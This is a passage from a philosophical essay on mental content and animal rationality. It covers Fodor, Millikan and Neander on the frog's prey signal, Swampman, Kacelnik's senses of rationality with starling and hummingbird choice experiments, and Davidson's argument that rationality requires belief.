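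Fodor looked for an answer that used neither functions nor history. He proposed his theory of asymmetric dependence in a 1987 book and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He started from what he called robustness: a symbol can mean "cow" even though things other than cows sometimes cause it, as Lancaster University's course notes *Fodor* explain. Suppose a horse at dusk makes someone think "cow". On Fodor's view, horses can do this only because cows do. If cows stopped causing the thought, horses would stop too. But if horses stopped causing it because the person had learned to look more carefully, cows still would. For Fodor, the thought is about cows because the dependence runs only one way.

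One Gifford lecturer questions whether the dependence runs only one way. The lecturer grants for the sake of argument that pictures of cats prompt the word "cat" only because cats do, but asks whether cats would still prompt it if the pictures did not. For the frog, the answer depends on how we imagine the change. If we gave it a sharper eye that could tell pellets from flies, pellets would stop causing the signal but flies would still cause it. If we gave it a duller eye that missed small dark specks, neither would cause it. The actual frog cannot tell them apart. Its responses to flies and to pellets both seem to depend on its response to small dark moving things, in which case a snap at a pellet is correct. We could count the snap as an error by considering only frogs with sharper eyes, but *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that the dependence has to hold among the laws that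 govern actual thinkers, not just in hypothetical cases that satisfy Fodor's conditions.

Fodor may not have avoided functions either. His laws apply to an "intact" perceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is presumably someone whose senses and thinking are working properly, so Fodor also needs an account of what it means for them to work properly.

### Typical effects and proper functions

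Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defines an item's function by its history. Roughly, an item has a proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. A heart has the function of pumping blood because the hearts of its owner's ancestors pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and pass on the genes for hearts. An item can also derive its function from whatever produced it, if the producer has the function of getting F done and normally does so by making items of that sort. This allows for new functions. Natural selection gave ducklings a mechanism for memorising what their mother looks like, so one duckling's memory of its mother has the function of helping it recognise her in particular, even if no memory had that function before.

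A thing's proper function can be very different from its typical effect, which is what it usually brings about in its usual circumstances. Millikan observes in *A Bet With Peacocke* that most sperm don't land anywhere near an egg, yet their tails are for propelling them into eggs. Sperm with tails exist today because a few in the past fertilised eggs. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan notes that bigger fish usually eat small fish, but getting eaten is not a function of any part of a small fish. Even a perfectly regular effect, such as the thumping sound a heart makes, may not be a function.

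A little arithmetic shows why a useful response can fail most of the time. Let p be the chance that a snap catches food, b the benefit of a catch, and c the cost of each snap. Snapping pays whenever

p × b > c

If a fly provides 20 units of energy and a snap uses 1, the frog gains energy on average as long as more than 5 percent of its snaps catch a fly. At 10 percent, it gains 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 unit per snap. So natural selection could preserve the snapping behavior even if most snaps caught nothing worth eating.

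If we judged systems by how reliably they produce their typical effects, we would have to say that sperm work well when they die without fertilizing an egg, because that is what they typically do. A defective can opener, another of Millikan's examples, may fail to open a can however hard someone forces it. Failing every time would not make it a good can opener. As with salt, regularity alone doesn't set a standard of correctness. The functionalist theories of mind described earlier face the same problem if a state's "typical" effects are just its common ones, because common effects don't determine which effects the state ought to have.

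Some philosophers explain malfunction without appealing to history, by treating it as a statistical departure from what is normal. But if a disease damaged the eyes of most living frogs, damaged eyes would be normal unless we also counted the healthy frogs of earlier generations, which brings in history. Robert Cummins defines a function as whatever an item contributes to some capacity of a larger system, so clouds arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle. This definition is useful for analysing how a system works, but Millikan objects that it gives an item only those functions the item can perform. A heart too diseased to pump would not have the function of pumping, so it could not be failing at it.

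### Food, or something small and dark?

Even if functions come from history, we still have to say how they give the frog's signal its content. Millikan looks at the signal's consumer, which is whatever uses the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. The consumer of the frog's signal is its prey-catching system. Millikan asks what had to be true when this system's use of the signal helped frogs survive. There had to be food where the frog snapped, since eating anything else did it no good. So on her view the signal means that there is frog food there, and a snap at a pellet is an error.

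*Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. The meaning of a call depends on how the monkeys that hear it respond, and on when that response would help them survive.

A call's meaning depends on how the monkeys that hear it respond and on when that response would help them survive.

Millikan's account doesn't require the signal to be reliable, only that it was right often enough to explain why the system survived. Nor does a lucky result make a signal true. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, and the form of the dance corresponds to a location by a regular rule. If a strong wind blows the bees off course and they happen on nectar somewhere else, the dance was still false, because that isn't how dances helped bees in the past. (Other philosophers also base content on structural resemblance.)

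Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is wrong with Millikan's method of assigning content. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and that is the only reason the mutation spreads. By Millikan's method, the state represents the absence of snorf, not the colour red. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this result and answers that a state need not represent what causes it. It is still odd to say that an animal that seems to be looking at something red is representing the absence of snorf.

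Karen Neander avoids this result by looking at the system that produces the signal. Natural selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it. The frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for detecting food. Selection favoured it for responding to small dark moving things, which were nutritious often enough, and Neander holds that the signal represents those things. She adds a rule to prevent the signal from representing the light that reaches the eye. Responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, so the signal represents the object.

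A snap at a pellet is therefore correct on Neander's account, but a frog can still make errors. A frog with brain damage may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, a study of zebrafish, mentions that damage to a region deep in the brain makes toads more inclined to catch large objects they normally avoid.

| Account | What the frog's signal represents | A snap at a pellet | A damaged frog's snap at a hand |
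|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Anything that causes it | Correct | Correct |
| Dretske | A fly or a small dark moving thing | Undecided | Error |
| Fodor, applied to the frog as it is | A small dark moving thing | Correct | Error |
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Error |
| Neander | A small dark moving thing | Correct | Error |

Critics of Neander object that the content she ascribes leaves out what makes snapping worth doing. Mendelovici (2012) raises a broader difficulty in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. If nothing is really coloured, our experiences of colour are wrong every time and in the same way. She argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble allowing for this possibility. Neander's seems to have the same trouble, because selection cannot favour a response to colours if there are none.

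*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. David Papineau thinks this need not matter for simple animals, since a creature without separate beliefs and desires may have no determinate content to discover. That seems reasonable for the frog. In the mixed tank, the 100 percent score measures how well the eye picks out specks, which is useful to someone studying vision, and the 50 percent score measures how well snapping feeds the frog. The frog need not believe anything to get either score. Its signal may lead only to a snap, which falls well short of the inferential connections that Brandom requires for belief.

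### Swampman

A historical account of functions has the strange consequence that an exact physical duplicate of a working organ can lack that organ's function. In 1987, Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles producing an exact physical duplicate of him, now known as Swampman. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends cannot tell them apart. But Swampman has no ancestors and nobody designed him, so on this account his heart-like organ pumps blood without having the function of doing so. If content depends on functions of this kind, he also has no beliefs. A frog duplicated in the same way would snap at flies and pellets exactly as an ordinary frog does, but none of its snaps would be right or wrong.

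Many people find this hard to accept. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, asks us to suppose that someone, perhaps oneself, has existed for exactly five minutes. He thinks we would still be comfortable citing reasons to explain this person's actions. Consciousness makes the case harder. If Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that he sees something red, and this seeming appears to have content. Dretske was willing to deny him consciousness as well.

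Millikan compares Swampman to fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means have mistaken fool's gold for gold because it has the marks by which they usually recognise gold. An accidental double like Swampman has all the marks of purpose but lacks the history that purpose consists in. She says that in the actual world nothing so complex and so well organised for its own survival has ever lacked such a history. Complex organisation is therefore an excellent sign of function, but it isn't what gives something a function, just as turning litmus red is a sign of acid but isn't what makes something an acid. Her theory is about what functions are, like the chemist's theory of water, and not about what people have in mind when they use the word "function". An imaginary case in which people would use the word differently therefore doesn't refute it.

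This reply protects the theory from intuitions about Swampman, but it is more convincing about hearts than about minds. We can accept that Swampman's heart has no purpose without giving up anything we care about, but it is harder to accept that he is not mistaken about anything when he walks into a glass door. If learning can create functions, as some versions of the theory allow, his mental states might begin to acquire content as he learned from such accidents, which makes the conclusion a little easier to accept.

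Someone who wants to assess only dispositions can still grade Swampman. If we decide that we want flies caught, we can give the swamp frog 50 percent in the mixed tank, the same score as its ordinary twin. But then we are setting the success condition ourselves, as the buyer did for the vending machine.

### Is the account still purely causal?

Millikan holds that all purpose belongs to the causal order. She defines proper function only in terms of copying, past effects and the survival of whatever had those effects, without appealing to belief or meaning. But the account is no longer purely dispositional. The frog and the swamp frog, a duplicate with no evolutionary history, would respond in the same way in every situation, yet only the ordinary frog can make a mistake. Anyone who derives a system's success condition from its proper function therefore has to consider its past as well as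 what it reliably does.

Some philosophers object that science should classify things by their causal powers, which Davidson and Swampman share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biologists already classify by history. If we sorted kidneys by what they can do now, we would have to count Swampman's as kidneys, but not those of many people on dialysis.

Basing content on history does weaken the claim that content explains behaviour. Ludwig points out that, on Dretske's theory, a state comes to control a movement because it indicated something in the past. The state gets the function of indicating that thing, and therefore its content, only once it controls the movement, so its content cannot have given it that control. This is a serious problem for Dretske, who wanted to show how beliefs explain actions. It is less serious for someone who needs content only to assess a response,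 since content can set the standard for a response without causing it.

A proper function also sets a standard without giving anyone a reason to approve of meeting it. Defenders of these theories generally agree that a function alone doesn't imply anything about what ought to happen. A tapeworm's hooks work properly when they grip the wall of someone's gut, but we don't call them rational for doing so.

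## Birds judged by the results of their choices

Biologists call whole animals rational when their choices turn out well, although nobody calls a tapeworm's hooks rational. Alex Kacelnik, a behavioural ecologist at Oxford who studies how birds choose food, argued in 2006 that the question of whether animals are rational has no definite answer, because different fields use the word so differently. He gave names to three of these uses.

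### Three senses of "rational"

The first is PP-rationality, the sense Kacelnik found in philosophy and psychology. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, explains that it concerns the process of reasoning and whether a creature forms its beliefs in response to appropriate reasons. E-rationality comes from economics. It requires someone's choices to be consistent with one another, as they would be if that person always maximised a single quantity, which economists call utility. B-rationality comes from biology. It requires an animal to behave as if it were designed to maximise its fitness, which is roughly its success in passing on its genes, but the animal doesn't have to aim at this.

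| Sense | What it assesses | Standard | Does it mention belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-rationality | Beliefs and how a creature reached them | Appropriate reasons | Yes |
| E-rationality | A set of choices | Consistency | No |
| B-rationality | Behaviour | Fitness | No |

An economist can check choices for consistency without knowing what the chooser thinks, though some economists go further and infer credences from the choices. The standard for B-rationality comes from natural selection, as it does for proper functions, but it is stricter because the animal must have done as well as it could, not just responded in a way that helped its ancestors.

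### Walking and flying for food

Biologists can rarely measure the fitness an animal gains from a single choice. For a hummingbird's choice of flower, they would have to compare the lifetime offspring of birds that fed on one kind with those of birds that fed on another. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, explains that they look for a "currency" instead, meaning something that an animal could keep track of during one feeding trip and that usually goes along with fitness. Energy is a common choice, but there are several ways to count it:

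gross rate = energy gained ÷ time

net rate = (energy gained − energy spent) ÷ time

efficiency = energy gained ÷ energy spent

Suppose, using invented figures, that a starling can gain 100 units of energy by flying for 25 seconds, which uses 50 units. It can gain the same 100 units by walking, which uses a quarter of a unit per second. A short walk is better than the flight and a very long one is worse, but the break-even point differs for each currency.

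| Currency | Score for the flight | Length of walk with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Gross rate | 4 units per second | 25 seconds |
| Net rate | 2 units per second | 44 seconds |
| Efficiency | 2 units gained per unit spent | 200 seconds |

In *To walk or to fly?*, Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001) had starlings choose between walking and flying for food. They set the amount of flying required for one food reward at 11 different values, and for each value they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds showed no preference between the two. Net rate of energy gain predicted these points better than gross rate or efficiency did.

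This assessment doesn't require the starlings to have beliefs about energy. The trigger is an offer of two ways to get food, the output is walking or flying, and the range of circumstances is the 11 levels of flight effort. The success condition is choosing the option with the higher net rate of energy gain, and it led to numerical predictions that could easily have turned out wrong.

However, the birds foraged for only a fraction of the time available, and none of the three currencies explains why they rested. Bautista and colleagues suggest that foraging and resting may carry different risks from predators, while walking and flying carry similar ones. Or it may have mattered that the effort for each reward was predictable. Either explanation could be right, but a biologist who can always look for a further factor will never have to conclude that starlings are not B-rational. As Bateson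 acknowledges, behavioural ecologists assume that animals ultimately maximise fitness, and test only which currency they use to do it. So the experiment is good evidence that starlings choose between walking and flying by net energy, but it doesn't test whether they are B-rational.

### Tests of consistency

Researchers can test E-rationality without knowing what an animal is maximising, because maximising anything should produce certain patterns of choice, such as transitivity. Someone who prefers a cherry to a pear, and a pear to an apple, should prefer a cherry to an apple. If she takes the apple over the cherry, no ranking of the three fruits fits her choices.

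Another is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that a preference between two options should stay the same when an inferior third option joins them. Animals seldom pick the same option every time, so researchers compare proportions. On the usual model, an animal chooses each option in proportion to its value V:

P(A) = V(A) ÷ [V(A) + V(B) + V(C)]

Dividing P(A) by P(B) gives V(A) ÷ V(B), which doesn't depend on C. This is the constant-ratio rule. Suppose flower A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. With only A and B on offer, a bird should make 60 percent of its visits to A and 40 percent to B. When C is added, the shares become 50, 33 and 17 percent, but A still gets one and a half times as many visits as B. A weaker requirement, called regularity, is that no option's share should rise when another option is added.

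### Hummingbirds and a third flower

Rufous hummingbirds don't always meet these requirements. Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, offered birds artificial flowers that all held 30 microlitres of sugar water on average. One kind always held the same amount, one varied a little and one varied a lot. The birds preferred the constant flower to either of the others when offered two kinds, but preferred the one that varied a little when offered all three.

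Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, tested whether decoys influence hummingbirds as they do human shoppers. Shoppers tend to choose a product more often when a shop adds a decoy that is worse than that product in every way but better than its rival in one. The researchers gave 16 wild males in Alberta a choice between a small, sweet flower and a large, less sweet one. They also tested each bird with a decoy flower that held less nectar than either and was less sweet than the small one. The shares below are averages from each bird's last 100 visits.

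| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Net energy per second | Visits without the decoy | Visits with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and sweet | 15 µl | 40% | 81.9 J | 41% | 28% |
| Large and weaker | 45 µl | 30% | 92.0 J | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 µl | 35% | 59.5 J | n/a | 17% |

Under the constant-ratio rule, the decoy would have taken visits from the other two flowers in proportion to their existing shares, leaving the large flower with about 49 percent and the small one with about 34. The large flower actually kept 54 percent, whereas the shopper theory predicted that the decoy would help the small, sweet flower.

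Some birds' choices changed a great deal. One bird made 55 visits to the small flower and 45 to the large one without the decoy, but 21 and 54 with it. Seven of the 16 birds broke regularity, though one of them only went from 61 visits to 62, which could easily be chance. The group's overall shift was statistically significant but not large, and on average the birds ranked the flowers by net energy both with and without the decoy. Bateson and colleagues call the birds irrational in the economists' sense but don't suggest that their choices were bad for them.

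### Lamb, ice cream and coffee

The hummingbirds may not have been inconsistent, because the consistency requirements apply only to a chooser who stays in the same state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call her irrational, because her state changes between choices.

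Experimenters can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them, and some options leave it better fed than others. The hummingbirds spent about a sixth of their visits on a poor decoy, so they may have been hungrier when it was there, and a hungrier bird has more to gain from the richer flower.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested the idea on starlings. The birds chose between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short wait. Both options had the same ratio of food to waiting time. Two decoys each had half that ratio. One gave a lot of food after a very long wait, and the other gave very little after a short one. Because a minute passed between feeding opportunities, birds that met the first decoy ate more over a session than birds that met the second.

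In one experiment, the researchers replaced the decoys with extra food that imitated their effect on the birds' food intake. The starlings preferred the large meal more strongly when they had eaten less. In another experiment, the researchers gave two groups of six starlings both decoys at different times. One group's choices violated both regularity and the constant-ratio rule when a period of higher intake was compared with one of lower intake. The researchers used extra food to even out the other group's intake, and its choices showed neither violation.

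With only six birds, the researchers could have missed a small direct effect of the decoys. But the experiment without decoys showed that a difference in feeding is enough to change the preference. The researchers don't claim that state explains every reported inconsistency, and they think the hummingbird results need further analysis. In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik also found that starlings choose consistently.

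### Fitness without consistency, and the reverse

Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio argued elsewhere that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to serve fitness. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) discuss their examples in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* Animals sometimes benefit from trying inferior options because they can find out whether anything has changed. Suppose one feeder gives 10 seeds a visit and another gives 6. A bird that makes one visit in 20 to the poorer feeder loses an average of 0.2 seeds per visit. But if the poorer feeder starts giving 20 seeds, the bird will find out and can gain an extra 10 per visit by switching. With several feeders, such visits could look like circular preferences.

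A bird that always took the smaller of two seeds would be perfectly consistent but might starve. Kacelnik and his co-authors give a real example from female ruffs, which are wading birds, and are worse off when they follow the constant-ratio rule.

Berg and Gigerenzer add a human case. A shopper with a long catalogue and little time looks only at the first and last items and takes the one she likes better. She prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. If the catalogue starts with *c* and ends with *b*, she takes *b*, even though *a* is in the middle. If the same items are reordered so that *a* is first and *c* is last, she takes *a*. To an economist, she has preferred *b* to *a* and then *a* to *b*. But her rule is systematic, and the time it saves may be worth more than the better item she sometimes misses.

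They also think the test can be too lenient, because a single choice can never fail it, only a pair of conflicting choices. A man who chooses an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday looks inconsistent, but the conflict disappears if we count Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple as different goods. We can defend the diner in the same way, by treating lamb before dinner and lamb after coffee as different options, but we could excuse almost anyone this way. As in the generality problem, the verdict depends on how finely we describe the case. Schuck-Paim and colleagues had a better defence for their starlings, because they changed how much the birds ate and observed the effect on the birds' preferences.

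Kacelnik and his co-authors still want to use the consistency requirements as a standard. Berg and Gigerenzer would rather study the processes behind choices and how well they suit an animal's surroundings. Veit rejects the idea of one true theory of rationality that could settle whether transitivity is required, and thinks the answer depends on the purpose of the model. That seems right for models. But someone who wants to assess an animal without mentioning belief needs to know what its choices are supposed to achieve, and consistency alone can't show this, since the bird that always takes the smaller seed is also consistent.

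### Plants and stomachs

B-rationality does specify what choices are supposed to achieve, but it applies to a great many things. Kacelnik allows that plants could be B-rational, and perhaps stomachs too. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, object that B-rationality is too easy to achieve, since any plant that has done well in evolution would count as rational. They think E-rationality is also too easy to achieve, since it could apply to a digestive system, or to an addict who obtains as much of a drug as possible.

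Someone who wants to do without belief could accept that perhaps a root growing towards water deserves the same kind of credit as a starling walking to a nearby worm. But then "rational" no longer distinguishes organisms that work things out from those that don't, and working things out is much of what people admire in a rational person.

Kacelnik also wants to keep this distinction, and New Caledonian crows show why. In his laboratory, a crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Nautilus' *Animals Are More Rational Than You Think* describes another puzzle that these crows can probably solve. Food lies on a platform out of reach, and pushing a button would tip the food off. One stick is too short to reach the button, but a second stick, wrapped in string beside the perch, fits onto the first and makes it long enough.

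Betty may have foreseen what a hook would do, or she may have bent the wire out of habit and kept going until something worked. She got the food either way, so we can't tell from her success which it was. Testing whether her choices are consistent wouldn't tell us either. How she arrived at the hook is a question about PP-rationality, a concept Kacelnik keeps even though it is hard to apply to animals. Bateson warns that simple rules and learned associations can often explain behaviour that looks like reasoning.

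Melis and Monsó point out that philosophers who ask whether animals are rational are asking about process. Their model of rationality is Sherlock Holmes weighing the evidence and judging that the butler is guilty. They distinguish explanations that refer to what an agent wants and thinks from explanations in terms of physiology or evolution. For example, a woman reaches for a glass because she is thirsty and thinks there is water in it. Her kidneys conserve water because of a hormone, and because natural selection favoured kidneys that did so. Behaviour can be E- and B-rational even if it has only physiological and evolutionary explanations.

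This is a strong argument against using results to decide whether animals are rational in the philosophers' sense, but a weaker one against replacing that sense with another. Melis and Monsó don't want to replace it, since they think many animals form beliefs in response to evidence.

### Between a stomach and Sherlock Holmes

Some philosophers have proposed standards of rationality that an animal could meet without reasoning like a detective, but that a stomach would fail. In *Minimal rationality*, Dretske requires behaviour to be under the control of thought, so that what the animal thinks explains what it does. The thought doesn't have to be a good reason, and the behaviour doesn't have to benefit the animal. A bird that has learned to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies may also refuse a viceroy, a similar-looking butterfly. It meets the standard because it acts on what it has learned,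 even though it may lose a meal. A plant that flowers at the right time gains more from its behaviour but fails the standard, because no thought controls its flowering.

Minimal rationality requires thought but not success, so it is neither stricter nor looser than B-rationality overall. It also reintroduces belief, because a bird that has learned to act on what it sees in this way meets Dretske's condition for belief.

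Millikan describes two styles of rationality. In one, an animal tries out possible actions in perception or imagination before it acts, as a squirrel seems to do when it studies a bird feeder from several sides and then leaps. She thinks people share this ability with many other animals. In the other, which may be unique to humans, people collect facts that have no immediate use and check them for contradictions. The squirrel has to represent the feeder and the gap in front of it, but it doesn't need a stock of claims to check for contradictions. The first style still depends on states that can be accurate or inaccurate, but those states are less like ordinary beliefs than a juror's opinion is.

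In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons for acting even if it has no concepts for those reasons. Its perceptions must combine with its intentions to make some actions reasonable from its own point of view, rather than produce the same response every time. It must also be able to make a mistake and try another way of reaching the same end. An animal may have this flexibility only in certain contexts, or "islands", for instance when looking for food but not when choosing a mate. Researchers can test for this flexibility, as they can for Bennett's requirement that a hunter have many ways of getting its prey, by blocking one route to the food and watching whether the animal finds another.

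Bateson offers a working definition for biologists who want to study the process of choice. The process is rational if the resulting behaviour shows flexible, goal-directed information processing based on representations of the state of the world. She deliberately leaves out consciousness because nobody can observe it in animals. The definition doesn't mention belief either, though what she calls representations may be beliefs. Bautista and colleagues could measure how well their starlings chose without asking whether the birds had such representations, but finding out whether Betty understood hooks requires asking a similar question about her.

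## Two dogs and the argument that rationality requires belief

In the early 1970s the American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, carries on to the oak, rears up on its hind legs and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would be right. The dog has made a mistake, though a sensible one, since barking up the oak would be reasonable if the cat were there.

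Davidson retells the story in "Rational Animals" (1982) to resist it. He asks what exactly the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and nothing the dog does shows whether it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. Davidson holds that a belief has fairly definite content, which it gets from its place among many other beliefs. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that this doesn't rule out dogs having beliefs. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, something other than language might supply the content of beliefs, and it is doubtful that all human beliefs are so definite.

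### Davidson's argument

Davidson's main argument doesn't depend on the oak. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A rational creature has propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so.
2. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
3. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
4. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

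It follows that a rational creature has language, so Malcolm's dog is not rational. But steps 1 and 2 are enough to show that rationality requires belief, and Davidson needs the other two only to exclude animals. Malcolm could accept the first two steps and say that his dog is rational because it has beliefs.

Step 1 is partly a decision about how to use the word "rational". Millar (2001), in *Rationality and higher-order intentionality*, distinguishes rational as opposed to non-rational, as people are and stones are not, from rational as opposed to irrational. Davidson uses the first sense, in which a rational creature is one that can be assessed for rationality at all. A biologist who calls a starling rational because it uses energy efficiently means something else, and can reject step 1 without contradicting Davidson.

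Step 3 is the weakest. Davidson supports it with the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. The man is surprised, and Davidson thinks surprise involves realising that an earlier belief was false, which takes the concept of belief. But this shows at most that surprise requires the concept. The man believed he had a coin before he checked, and he would have believed it if he had never checked. Making a mistake is different from recognising one, and the dog at the oak seems to have made a mistake whether or not it can recognise one.

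Roskies argues that steps 3 and 4 are never both true on the same reading of "concept of belief". On a demanding reading, having the concept means understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Many psychologists think children first understand this at about four, yet two-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so step 3 is false. Other psychologists think infants understand false belief before they can talk, in which case step 4 is false.

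On a modest reading, to have the concept of belief is just to grasp that things may not be as one takes them to be, and surprise is good evidence of that grasp. Roskies describes an experiment in which Karen Wynn put a toy behind a screen while a five-month-old watched, and then added a second. Infants looked longer when the screen came down to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. If the longer look is surprise, step 4 is false again. Davidson could say that a long look falls short of surprise in his sense, but the more thinking he says surprise requires, the harder it is to see why every believer must be capable of it.

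Chimpanzees also seem to grasp that appearances can mislead. Melis and Monsó describe a test by Krachun and colleagues in which chimpanzees chose between a large grape that a lens made look small and a small grape that a lens made look large. All of them passed. They could in theory have learned a rule to pick whatever looks smaller, but chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn one.

Davidson had another reason for step 4. He thought a creature could get the idea of being wrong only by comparing its responses with another creature's responses to the same thing. *Donald Davidson*, a set of course notes from Florida State University, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor evening light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other can notice the mismatch. A monkey living alone could make the same error but would have nothing to compare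 it with. As Roskies points out, the comparison doesn't require speech. But it does require each monkey to treat the other as part of the outside world already, so it can't be the source of the idea of an outside world.

### Which comes first?

If we give up steps 3 and 4, we are left with the claim that rationality requires belief. Davidson also held the reverse, that belief requires rationality. If we see a man take an umbrella and conclude that he expects rain, we are assuming that he wants to stay dry and acts sensibly on what he thinks. If he were just as likely to carry an umbrella because he expected sunshine and wanted to get wet, we could not infer from the umbrella what weather he expected. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, any set of beliefs must largely conform to norms of rationality and consistency.

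Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by considering how we predict behavior. When we take what he calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this works well enough, he holds, the system has beliefs. Melis and Monsó note that this standard is low enough that even a thermostat may meet it.

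So neither rationality nor belief can be defined first. We could define them together without a vicious circle, as Lewis defined all the mental states together by their roles in a single theory. But this mutual dependence is awkward for anyone who plans to identify beliefs by their causes and effects before asking whether they are rational.

Jaegwon Kim pressed this difficulty against W. V. Quine in "What Is 'Naturalized Epistemology'?" (1988). Quine had proposed that philosophers stop asking what justifies beliefs and study, as a branch of psychology, how stimulation of the senses leads people to their theories of the world. Kim argued that such a psychologist would first have to find out what people believe, which requires interpreting them as largely rational. She would then be applying the standards that Quine wanted to leave out, and if she dropped every normative notion, she would have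 no beliefs to study.

Kim's argument is a problem for Goldman, who used the word "believes" on the understanding that it involves no epistemic appraisal. It is much less of a problem for someone who wants to replace belief, since she has already given it up. Even if belief requires norms, it doesn't follow that norms require belief. A diseased heart, for example, fails to meet a standard although it believes nothing. But if Kim is right, someone who wants to replace belief can't drop the word and go on checking whether a system's states fit the evidence and one another, because that is how we find out what people believe.

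### How much rationality does belief need?

Cherniak (1981) accepts in *Minimal Rationality* (which shares its title with Dretske's paper) that belief requires some rationality, but thinks philosophers have asked for far too much. He begins with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs straight to the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he knew what she wanted and what she believed about fires.

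If belief required no rationality, Holmes could not have predicted anything, since any action would be compatible with any beliefs. An ideally rational agent would do everything that its beliefs and desires made appropriate and, on the most extreme version, would believe everything that followed from its beliefs. Nobody meets that standard, since any claim *p* implies "*p* and *p*", "*p* and *p* and *p*", and so on without end. Even useful logical work can take too long. Testing 60 yes-or-no beliefs for consistency by checking every combination of true and false would mean checking 2⁶⁰ combinations, which would take about 36,000 years at a million a second. Cherniak observes that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy would have limits of this kind.

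He therefore proposes a minimal condition. A creature with beliefs and desires must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that they make appropriate, and must not attempt too many inappropriate ones. It must also draw some of the useful inferences. Someone who never draws any such inference, however badly he needs it, doesn't really believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining and that he is standing below the dam. Cherniak says that a young child with no language can make inferences in this sense simply by acting appropriately because of its beliefs and desires.

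The condition doesn't break the circle, even though it sounds like a description of dispositions, because "appropriate" means appropriate to the creature's own beliefs and desires. Cherniak has shown that the rationality in the circle can be modest, and another of his points helps someone who hopes to do without belief. A thinker has to select which inferences are worth making, and if she selected them all by further inferences, she would never start. Even the most careful reasoner must therefore rely at some stage on mechanisms that select inferences without reasoning. These mechanisms are reliable dispositions rather than beliefs, and learning or natural selection may have shaped them.

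Lisa Bortolotti goes further in "Intentionality without Rationality" (2005). Defenders of Davidson usually say that we can attribute an irrational belief to someone only against a background of rational ones. Bortolotti replies that this fails to account for delusions, which psychiatrists and philosophers commonly describe as irrational beliefs. A man with the Capgras delusion, for example, might insist that an impostor has replaced his wife. He may offer no good evidence, dismiss everything said against it and make no effort to find his real wife, yet most people would still say he believes it.

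How much this shows depends on what kind of background Davidson's defenders require. If the belief has to fit well with the man's other beliefs and actions, the delusion is a good counterexample. It is less clear that the delusion violates Cherniak's condition, since a man who refuses to eat with "the impostor" is doing something appropriate to his belief. Schwitzgebel might say that the man only partly believes the delusion. Malcolm's dog is in a better position than this man, because its barking fits what it saw.

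### The dog at the crossroads

The dog in an older example seems to reason as well as believe. In a story that ancient writers credited to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog follows its prey to where the road divides into three. It sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the prey had taken one of the three roads and that, since it hadn't taken either of the first two, it had taken the third. Logicians call the two-option version of this argument a disjunctive syllogism: A or B, not A, therefore B.

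José Luis Bermúdez offers a more modest explanation, which he calls proto-logic. The dog needs only pairs of contrary ideas, such as *present* and *absent*, and a disposition to expect the prey to be present in one place when it is absent from another. It doesn't need the word "not", or any way of denying a whole claim.

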